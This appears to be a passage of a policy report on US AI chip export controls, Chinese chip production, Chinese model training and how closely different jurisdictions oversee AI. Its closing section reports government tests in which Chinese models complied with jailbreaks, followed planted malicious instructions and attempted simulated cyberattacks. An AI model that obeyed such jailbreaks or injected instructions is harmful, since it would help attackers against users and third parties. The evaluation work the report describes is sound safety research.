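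The rule can therefore account for at most the second part of Z.ai's delay. A researcher who only counted late Chinese models after 19 November would blame export controls for some delays that American companies' technical defences caused. The two measures may also compound each other's effects. Distillation lets a developer do less of its own training and experiments, so a company that loses access to good answers needs more compute just when compute becomes harder to rent. Z.ai has responded partly by getting more out of a smaller model. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and, according to Z.ai, performs as well as models three or four times that size.

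On Tencent's earnings call on 18 November, the company's president, Martin Lau, said that the next version of Hunyuan would now take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Executives usually try to reassure investors on such calls, so his admission of a delay is more credible than a similar remark from an unnamed source. Lau did not say how long the delay would be.

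Tencent saw no impact on its cloud business, which mainly runs finished models and can run them on Chinese chips. Its statements fit the view that the rule hurts training much more than inference.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was less definite, saying it was too early to know how the restrictions would affect the company's Qwen models. He said chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, could already support training very large models, though Alibaba has a reason to praise the chips because it plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange. But he warned that the rule would affect products and services in 2027.

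### Where the demand went

The best evidence comes from the budgets of the largest Chinese technology companies. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It may now give Chinese suppliers up to half of the money it had set aside to rent or buy Nvidia hardware. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). None of the three has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

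Money that moves to Chinese suppliers may not buy as much compute. Reuters' sources said that Chinese factories could not keep up with demand. The November rule worsened the shortage by also tightening the conditions under which foreign factories may make advanced chips for Chinese designers. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has suspended some of those orders. A rule that covered only remote access would probably have sent more work to Chinese chips than this one will.

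Part of the demand will go unmet, at least for a while. Three of the sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. But Tencent's chief strategy officer told investors on 18 November that its cash spending might fluctuate around its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Tencent may have changed its plans in the two weeks between these accounts, or the source may be wrong. Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Given these possible cutbacks and the expected delays at Moonshot and Tencent, less development is the best-supported early effect of the rule.

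Chinese renters would gain little by moving to another foreign country, because the data-centre licence applies in Japan and Finland just as it does in Malaysia. Garcia Herrero reports that deals in Japan are already under review and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland may fall under the rule. A smuggler could gain more from moving to an unlisted country, since a trader there can still order chips without a licence by claiming they are for local use.

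The United States itself is an exception. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad. If they did so on a large scale, controls on Southeast Asia would have pushed Chinese training towards the United States. American officials would presumably be reluctant to allow this, and the Remote Access Security Act would give them a way to stop it.

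Clusters below the threshold could in theory absorb some of the demand. A Chinese customer can still rent roughly 200 B300s at one site or a group of linked sites without triggering the licence requirement. That is enough for experiments and training modest models. But if sellers refuse to supply any neocloud with Chinese customers, mainly providers that already have their chips will be able to offer this. None of the reports describes contracts clustered just below the limit, but such contracts would take more than a few weeks to come to light.

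Smuggling may have grown, but the higher grey-market price doesn't prove it, because prices would also rise if fewer chips were getting through while demand stayed the same. Some Nvidia hardware that data centres had ordered for Chinese tenants now needs new buyers. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, and that a vendor in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post he also sells to Russians and Iranians. A chip that moves from a known data centre in Johor to a trader in Shenzhen becomes much harder for the US government to trace. The public accounts don't show how many of the chips on sale will take that route.

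Much of the unused rental capacity seems to be heading for American customers instead. Jain told Bloomberg that Asian neoclouds with Chinese clients have excess capacity and are "trying to broker it into the US", and that they are also looking for customers in Western Europe (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). Jain wants to run a marketplace for this kind of trade, so he has an interest in describing it as busy, and he did not name any buyer or seller. Long waits for new chips make his account plausible, because a developer that can't get a B300 for half a year may be willing to rent one in Malaysia now. In that case, frontier training would move from Chinese developers to American or European ones while the chips stayed where they are, so a count of chips by country would not show this change.

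Chinese companies have tended to train models abroad and run them at home, but SemiAnalysis suggests they may now do the reverse, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Running a model takes less compute at any one site than a large training run does, so it fits more easily below the threshold. ByteDance has another reason to keep hardware abroad, because BIS exempts the recommendation systems of social media companies. In 2026, Thailand approved a $24.8 billion infrastructure project for ByteDance's TikTok app, and some of it may go ahead without a licence. Yicai Global quotes a data-centre expert who expects operators in the region to find customers outside China or install Chinese-made chips. With Chinese chips, they could keep serving Chinese developers without Nvidia hardware.

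A lot of Chinese demand in Southeast Asia may not have moved. Shipments already in transit have until 21 December to arrive, and operators with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The stated penalty for missing the February deadline is future export restrictions, which may not worry an operator that already has all the American chips it wants. Garcia Herrero suggests watching Malaysia's server imports, US licence approvals for Chinese tenants, and whether American cloud companies take over the space those tenants leave. The trade truce between the United States and China ends on 10 January, so the two governments could bargain over the rule before the licence deadline.

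## Production and performance of Chinese AI chips

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance can shift their spending from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers only as fast as those suppliers can make chips. A developer that trains on Chinese chips is less exposed to US export rules than one that rents chips abroad or buys them from a smuggler, because no American company sold the hardware or can cut off the supply. In 2026 the supply of Chinese chips is still limited, mainly because China cannot make enough memory.

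### What holds production back

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with fast memory that feeds them data. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, for logic dies and increasingly on CXMT, a Chinese memory company, for HBM.

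US controls restrict sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. China's SMIC therefore has to print its finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million in the same area.

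A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so a smaller share of large dies work. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 square millimetres each, and Epoch thinks Huawei shrank them to get more working dies from each wafer. Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that it takes about eight months from starting a wafer at SMIC to finishing an Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

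SMIC's factories are probably not the tightest limit on production, however. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC will be able to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If all of that capacity went to Huawei's AI chips, SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year, but phone processors and other companies' AI chips also use it.

Memory is much scarcer. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on them took effect in December 2024. Epoch thinks this is enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects the stock to run out in 2026. Huawei also got round export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million logic dies made by TSMC, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate reported by The Decoder, an AI news site. When analysts took apart a 910C, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South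 Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Many of the AI chips designed in China and produced in 2025 thus relied on logic dies and memory manufactured abroad.

Software limits what developers can do with the chips they get. The most demanding AI companies have used Nvidia's CUDA, the software layer between a program and the chip, for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, reports that the Huawei version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, supports only some of the Nvidia version's features, and that which ones it supports varies between releases.

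### How many chips, and how much compute

Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch bases the 2026 figure on the memory available for each chip. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million. SemiAnalysis estimated 507,000 chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
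|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore still depend on foreign memory. Half are 950PRs, which Huawei designed to process users' prompts, one stage of running a model. Their slower memory makes them a poor choice for training.

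Epoch converts the 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million for Nvidia's 2026 output. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the share would be only 6 percent. The totals imply that a 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8. The 910C is older but counts for more because its dies are larger. On those weights, the 750,000 chips better suited to training add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, less than the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia holds.

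Some press forecasts look similar to Epoch's but count something else. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei would make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, a figure that includes stock. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips. Huawei's rival Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it needs the same scarce SMIC capacity and HBM as Huawei. If Cambricon met its target with chips as fast as the Ascend 950, it would add about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

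The compute that developers can actually use also depends on how busy they keep the chips:

*usable compute = number of chips × performance per chip × utilisation*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30 percent for a large language model trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Suppose all of Huawei's 2026 chips trained models at that rate, and all of Nvidia's at 40 percent, an assumed figure for a well-run cluster. In fully used H100s, the year's output would be:

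*Huawei: 1.5 million × 0.59 × 0.30 ≈ 265,000*

*Nvidia: 5.9 million × 3.9 × 0.40 ≈ 9.2 million*

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but would supply only about 3 percent as much usable compute. Low utilisation accounts for the smallest part of the gap, though it may be the easiest to improve. Raising utilisation from 30 to 40 percent would give Huawei as much additional usable compute as making another 500,000 chips.

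Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei planned to ship a system with up to 8,192 by the end of 2026. In that larger system, data travelling between distant chips must pass through shared connections that can become congested. Epoch thinks this approach could narrow the performance gap if engineered well, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to assume that it has.

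Huawei will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT, which is for training, will arrive three quarters early, as Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, but Huawei admitted at the event where it announced the new dates that supply could not keep up with demand.

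### Models trained on Chinese chips

Many reports of models "on Huawei chips" are about running a finished model, which is much easier than training one. Training begins with pretraining, when a developer starts with random weights and uses most of the compute. In post-training, the developer adjusts weights that already work, which it may have produced on Nvidia hardware.

Pretraining on Huawei's Ascend chips was hard in 2025. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

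Huawei had more success with its own models. It used simulations to choose the design of Pangu Ultra MoE, because trying out designs on real hardware would have cost too much. Much of the remaining work went into reducing the time chips spent exchanging data. Huawei says the model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu et al., 2025) describes another Huawei model, which handles images as well as text. Its developers wrote a new training framework to change the "common perception" that Ascend chips are unsuitable for training such models efficiently. The larger version has 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active, the same as DeepSeek-V3, so it may have started from weights that DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips.

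Z.ai trained GLM-Image, an image model released in January 2026, entirely on Huawei hardware and software, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip*. It is less certain that Z.ai trained its language model GLM-5 only on Huawei's Ascend chips. *GLM-5*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, attributes that claim to Reuters, but sceptics point out that Z.ai's announcement mentions deploying the model on Chinese chips and not training it on them.

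The best evidence that Chinese chips can now handle a very large training run comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. On 30 June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token (a word or part of one). Meituan's documentation for the model, *LongCat-2.0*, describes training on more than 35 trillion tokens without having to return to an earlier saved version. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the training used a cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls LongCat-2.0 the largest model yet trained fully on such chips.

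Meituan did a lot of engineering to keep the system stable. Tabbit's summary of the company's technical blog lists software that detects accidental changes to single bits, finds faults automatically and reroutes traffic around broken links. The resulting model, LongCat-2.0, was competitive on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. It scored 59.5, slightly above GPT-5.5 and well below Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2.

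Meituan has not named the chip. In *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, xyzlabs explains that outsiders inferred it was the Ascend 910C from clues such as the amount of memory per die. If they are right, the training probably relied partly on silicon from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

The training took about 10²⁵ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could do that in a month. At Pangu's 30 percent utilisation, 50,000 910Cs would take about ten days, or 500,000 chip-days. Meituan reports "millions of accelerator-days", which suggests much lower utilisation unless the figure includes other experiments or counts chips differently. In rated performance, 50,000 910Cs equal about 40,000 H100s, or less than 3 percent of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

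| Model | Work done on Chinese chips | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | Full training | Huawei's technical paper |
| MindVL (2025) | Full multimodal training | Huawei's technical paper; starting weights unclear |
| GLM-Image (2026) | Full training | Z.ai's announcement |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Disputed | Second-hand claim |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Running the model; post-training by others | Says nothing about pretraining |
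| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | Full training | Meituan's documentation; chip unnamed |

TechInsights (2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4 runs on Huawei chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips, including training on operations research documents. Neither source establishes which chips DeepSeek used to train the original models.

Developers still seem to prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. LongCat-2.0 shows that training on Chinese chips works, but not that developers would choose them over Nvidia's.

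### Whether the controls speed up self-reliance

Critics of the controls argue that denying China American chips helps Chinese companies learn to replace them. The controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Huawei has forecast AI chip revenue of $12 billion in a single year. The controls also give Beijing a reason to spend more, and in 2024 the state opened the third and largest round of its national chip fund.

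The controls may matter most for software. Nvidia's lead in software comes partly from customers who push its chips to their limits and report problems. Epoch thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, since scarce compute gives them a strong reason to get the most out of each chip. Many also publish their models and may be more willing than American companies to share design details with a chipmaker. Epoch thinks this process is still at an early stage.

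China's policy of self-reliance is older than the controls, however, so some of the progress since 2022 would have happened anyway. China set up its chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, the year before the US put the company on the Entity List and four years before the first country-wide chip controls.

The controls also cover the lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory that Chinese chipmakers need. Banning sales of finished chips sends customers to Huawei, but the bans on equipment and memory limit how many chips Huawei can sell them. The limit on supply matters more at present because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. Customers who switch from Nvidia therefore cannot increase Huawei's output this year, although higher profits could pay for more factories later.

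The controls have probably increased China's effort to make AI chips while reducing the number it has made so far. Without them, Huawei could have kept buying foreign memory and having TSMC make its dies. It would have been less self-reliant, but it would have had more and better chips to sell. The controls could increase China's chip output in the 2030s if the extra effort produces equipment that Chinese firms would not otherwise have developed.

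### What studies of earlier controls found

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined what happened when the US put Chinese companies and institutions on its export blacklists. The researchers combined the lists with data on which firms supply which, then compared affected firms with similar unaffected ones before and after each listing.

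Blacklisted Chinese firms lost American suppliers and formed new relationships with Chinese ones. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, so they seem to have replaced most of those they lost. Non-American companies that already sold to the blacklisted firms also earned more revenue after the blacklisting. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Chinese firms bought more from ASML until the Dutch government restricted sales.

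A supplier count doesn't measure quality. If Huawei loses TSMC and gains SMIC, it still has one supplier of logic dies, but the new supplier's best process fits half as many transistors into the same area. The study is therefore good evidence that Chinese firms look for domestic suppliers after a ban, but weak evidence that they end up with equally good products. It also covers many kinds of technology besides AI chips.

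The 156 affected American suppliers lost a total of $130 billion in market value, and their revenue fell by 8.6 percent. They did not find enough new customers at home or in allied countries within three years. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers who were not on any list, perhaps because they feared these customers would resell to a blacklisted firm. Nvidia's dealers reacted similarly to the November 2026 rule.

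Liu and colleagues found that Chinese importers did more research after the 2007 US rule on civilian goods with military uses. They also found that Chinese companies already supplying those importers with similar goods more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the restricted products, while their other applications did not rise significantly. For AI chips, the closest equivalents to these suppliers are Chinese makers of memory and chip equipment, whose progress matters most for production.

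Yet the importers' total purchases of the restricted goods from abroad fell by 55 percent, so suppliers in other countries did not fully replace the lost supply. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes another study of controls between 2007 and 2019, which found that affected Chinese firms produced more high-quality innovations. These studies support the claim that controls stimulate research, but none shows that a target country ended up with more of the restricted product than if it had kept importing.

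### The H20 and H200 as a test

Nvidia and some of its supporters argue that selling slightly weaker American chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. The US has now reopened sales twice, which provides some evidence about whether this works.

The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. Within weeks, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and urged companies not to buy the chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said of the company's position in China that "we have now dropped to zero".

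In January 2026 the US began considering licences for the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25 percent of sales, but Beijing blocked most imports. In July Beijing told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each had to state how many it wanted and why. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-reliance.

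Beijing was considering allowing about 200,000 H200s, less than half of what Chinese companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the requests came to more than 400,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of Huawei's output for the year.

Few of those chips arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, even though the US had licensed more buyers. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. Each company's US licence was for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) adds that these chips had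 to stay in Hong Kong, which didn't have the electricity to run them. Erich Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 reached the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s in China.

The episodes suggest that Washington cannot weaken demand for Chinese chips simply by allowing sales, because Beijing can restrict imports whenever they threaten Huawei and relax the restrictions when developers run short. If it does both, American chips add to China's compute without taking many customers from its chipmakers. If all 200,000 H200s had arrived, they would have added about 40 percent to Huawei's 2026 output of chips suited to training.

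The same evidence weakens the claim that US controls created the demand for Huawei's chips, since Beijing was willing to create that demand itself by keeping Nvidia out. But Beijing might have been less strict if the US had never cut off supplies, and Chinese officials who had watched Washington ban, allow and tax the same products had good reason not to depend on them. Neither episode shows what would happen if the US offered its best chips with a credible promise to keep selling them.

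### Beyond the reach of US conditions

A licence for an American chip can require the buyer to screen remote users, submit to inspections or keep the chip in a particular country. Future licences could also require safety tests for models trained on the chip. A company that ignores the conditions risks losing access to new chips, repairs and software support. This gives the US some influence over a cluster in Malaysia, and a little even over licensed H200s in China.

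The US government has no such influence over a model that Meituan trains on Huawei chips in China. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. That warning may deter a Malaysian data-centre company that also needs Nvidia chips, but it is unlikely to deter a Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia anyway. The Chinese government could attach its own conditions to Huawei's chips, but outsiders would have to rely on it to enforce them.

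Rented and smuggled chips matter more today than Chinese-made ones because they supply more of the compute that Chinese developers use. Both still depend on American products, so the US can reduce renting and smuggling by tightening its rules or enforcing them better. Once a Chinese supply chain can work without foreign parts, further restrictions on American chips will not limit it.

Chinese chip production could become a problem for oversight even if it stays below American production. Huawei's 750,000 training-capable chips for 2026 would be enough for fifteen clusters the size of Meituan's. If Huawei starts to export in quantity, governments elsewhere could also offer developers large clusters without American conditions. For now, demand inside China leaves few chips for export.

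## Whether oversight is weaker where the computing goes

Training a model on rented chips in Malaysia instead of in China reduces oversight only if the work is harder to monitor in Malaysia. The US chip tiers don't show whether it is, because officials ranked countries by the risk that chips would reach a rival, not by how well each country supervises the people who train models.

Ranking countries by how closely they supervise AI would produce quite different tiers from those in the AI Diffusion Framework. The framework put France and Germany in the top tier and Poland and Portugal in the middle one, although the same EU law on AI applies in all four. Britain was in the top tier although it has no statute that makes developers test their most capable models. Singapore has a government-backed AI safety institute, yet it is now one of the five countries that need licences because of diversion.

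### What each government requires

The table compares seven jurisdictions on legal duties, outside testing, reporting and the power to stop a training run.

| Place | Legal safety duties on developers | Outside tests of models | Reports on large training runs or cloud customers | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | California law; no general federal duty | Voluntary | No general duty; chip rules cover some customers | No dedicated power |
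| European Union | Yes, for models on the EU market | AI Office can order them | Developers report very large models | Can block or recall a model; no explicit power before release |
| China | Yes, for services to the Chinese public | Officials test before approval | Filing covers services, not training runs | Broad state power over companies |
| Malaysia | Voluntary guidelines | No regular programme | None for training | No dedicated power |
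| Singapore | Voluntary guidelines | Voluntary, through its safety institute | None for training | No dedicated power |
| Thailand | Voluntary guidelines | No regular programme | None for training | No dedicated power |
| United Arab Emirates | Voluntary principles | No regular programme | US chip licences require some reporting | State influence over the main companies |

In the United States, the strictest duties come from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries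 of the risks from models they use only internally. The law does not require outside tests, though a developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators. The law also gives no official the power to halt a training run.

Federal oversight is mostly voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests American models by agreement with their developers. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government can still act abruptly, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models for almost three weeks.

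The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold and backs it with stronger powers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that this duty can begin in the planning phase, because developers allocate compute for a large run in advance. The early start matters because, at 40 percent utilisation, a cluster as large as the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia would pass 10²⁵ operations in about twelve hours.

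Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers the office can use in sequence. First, it can demand documents. Second, it can test a model, either directly or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. Third, it can order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

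So far, little of this oversight has been put into practice. The unit responsible for the riskiest models is small, and Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission plans to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those fail. Christoph's closest precedent is the EU's law on large online platforms, under which the Commission opened several cases in the first year but imposed no fines.

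China regulates AI services more closely than AI training. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials also test the model themselves by asking it questions before they approve it. The national standard for these assessments mostly covers political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights, with much less on whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The measures also exempt research that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. A government-backed framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control over AI, but it is voluntary.

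Chinese officials can already tell companies which chips to buy, so they hardly need a special power to stop a dangerous project. It is much less clear whether they would learn of the danger in time, or would consider the same things dangerous that an American or European regulator would.

In Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the UAE, developers of frontier models have few binding safety duties. Malaysia and Thailand have been preparing AI laws but have relied on guidelines in the meantime. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export American AI chips. This makes smuggling harder but gives the government no information about what anyone trains on the chips that stay in the country.

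### Which duties move with the developer

Where a company trains its models makes little difference to its main legal duties. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. If Moonshot offers Kimi K3 there, it has the same duties whether it trained the model in Thailand or Beijing. California's duties depend on the size of the training run and of the company, so OpenAI would have to publish the same report on a model trained in Abu Dhabi as on one trained in Texas. China's filing duty depends on who uses the service.

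Training a model in Europe does not by itself bring it under the AI Act. If Moonshot had leased the European cluster it was looking for and used it only to train a model for Chinese customers, the Act's duties on models would not have applied. European courts would have had jurisdiction over the machines, but Moonshot would not have had to notify the AI Office.

Many Chinese developers are also too small for California's main duties. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the state's revenue threshold. Meituan has far more revenue, but its LongCat-2.0 took roughly 10²⁵ operations to train, close to the EU's computing threshold and a tenth of California's.

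A right to regulate a company is also harder to enforce when the company is foreign. The Next Web reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer its questions, wherever the company is based. The maximum fine for Z.ai would be €15 million, more than a tenth of its 2025 revenue, and the Commission could also bar Z.ai's models from the European market. Neither penalty is much of a threat to a company that earns little in Europe and keeps its assets elsewhere.

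Some forms of control depend on where the chips are. Local police can search a data centre, inspectors can visit it, and a government can order the operator to turn it off. The host government also knows how much electricity the site uses. American licence conditions depend partly on location, because they apply to particular chips in a particular place, but the authority behind them is the US government.

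The US and EU compute thresholds are more compatible than the laws themselves. A customer who stayed just below the US data-centre threshold, with about 760 H100s, would need more than a year at 40 percent utilisation to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Customers who split off small clusters to avoid the licence are therefore unlikely to be training the models that European regulators worry about most.

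### The plan to identify cloud customers

The United States once planned to get this information from cloud providers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The identity checks were based on an executive order of January 2021, and the reporting of training runs on the October 2023 order, which has since been revoked.

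The Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have given the government notice when a foreign customer was training a large model on rented American machines. No chip rule provides such notice. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not finalised as of March 2025, and the department does not seem to have revived it since.

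Identity checks have instead come in through export controls, and they are uneven. Chinese buyers of H200s must screen out military users and blacklisted companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Under the November rule, data centres abroad must know where the ultimate parent of any large customer is based. Later changes of use also count, so a single check at the time of purchase is not enough.

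The operator of a data centre in Virginia has no equivalent general duty, though it must comply with sanctions and other restrictions on particular customers. This would matter if Chinese developers moved to American data centres, which appear to fall outside the November rule. American officials would have far more legal power over the machines than they have in Malaysia, but they might have to rely on the cloud provider to tell them what was happening.

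The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that would let BIS regulate rentals directly, could fill part of the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* expects that implementing it would require more customer checks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and should cover more services. Even a broad version would aim to keep restricted customers out, so the government could learn who was renting the chips without learning whether their model was dangerous.

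### What tests of Chinese models have found

Tests of DeepSeek's models give some idea of how developers behave when few laws require them to make a model safe. CAISI published its first major evaluation of these models in September 2025. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards), the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working with.

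In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found that the model was the most capable from China at the time but still behind the leading American ones. Such results show how much harm a model might be able to do, but not how readily it would help someone do it.

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 found mixed results on safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious requests, even with a public jailbreak, and none of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail. Chinese safeguards seem to have improved since the DeepSeek tests, though CAISI changed its tests as well as the models,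 so the scores are not directly comparable.

Two weeks later the American and British governments published joint results for Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never became able to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did in about half of the cases.

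K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models were tested with some protections turned off, so their scores do not show what an ordinary user could get them to do. K3 is less capable at these attacks, but an ordinary user meets fewer obstacles when using it. K3's one success is less alarming because the simulated network had no active defenders.

These tests did not depend on where the developers trained their models. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own rented servers, without using Z.ai's service. It could have done the same if Z.ai had trained the model in Malaysia. But outside testers learn nothing from the released weights about models the company keeps to itself or about accidents during training.

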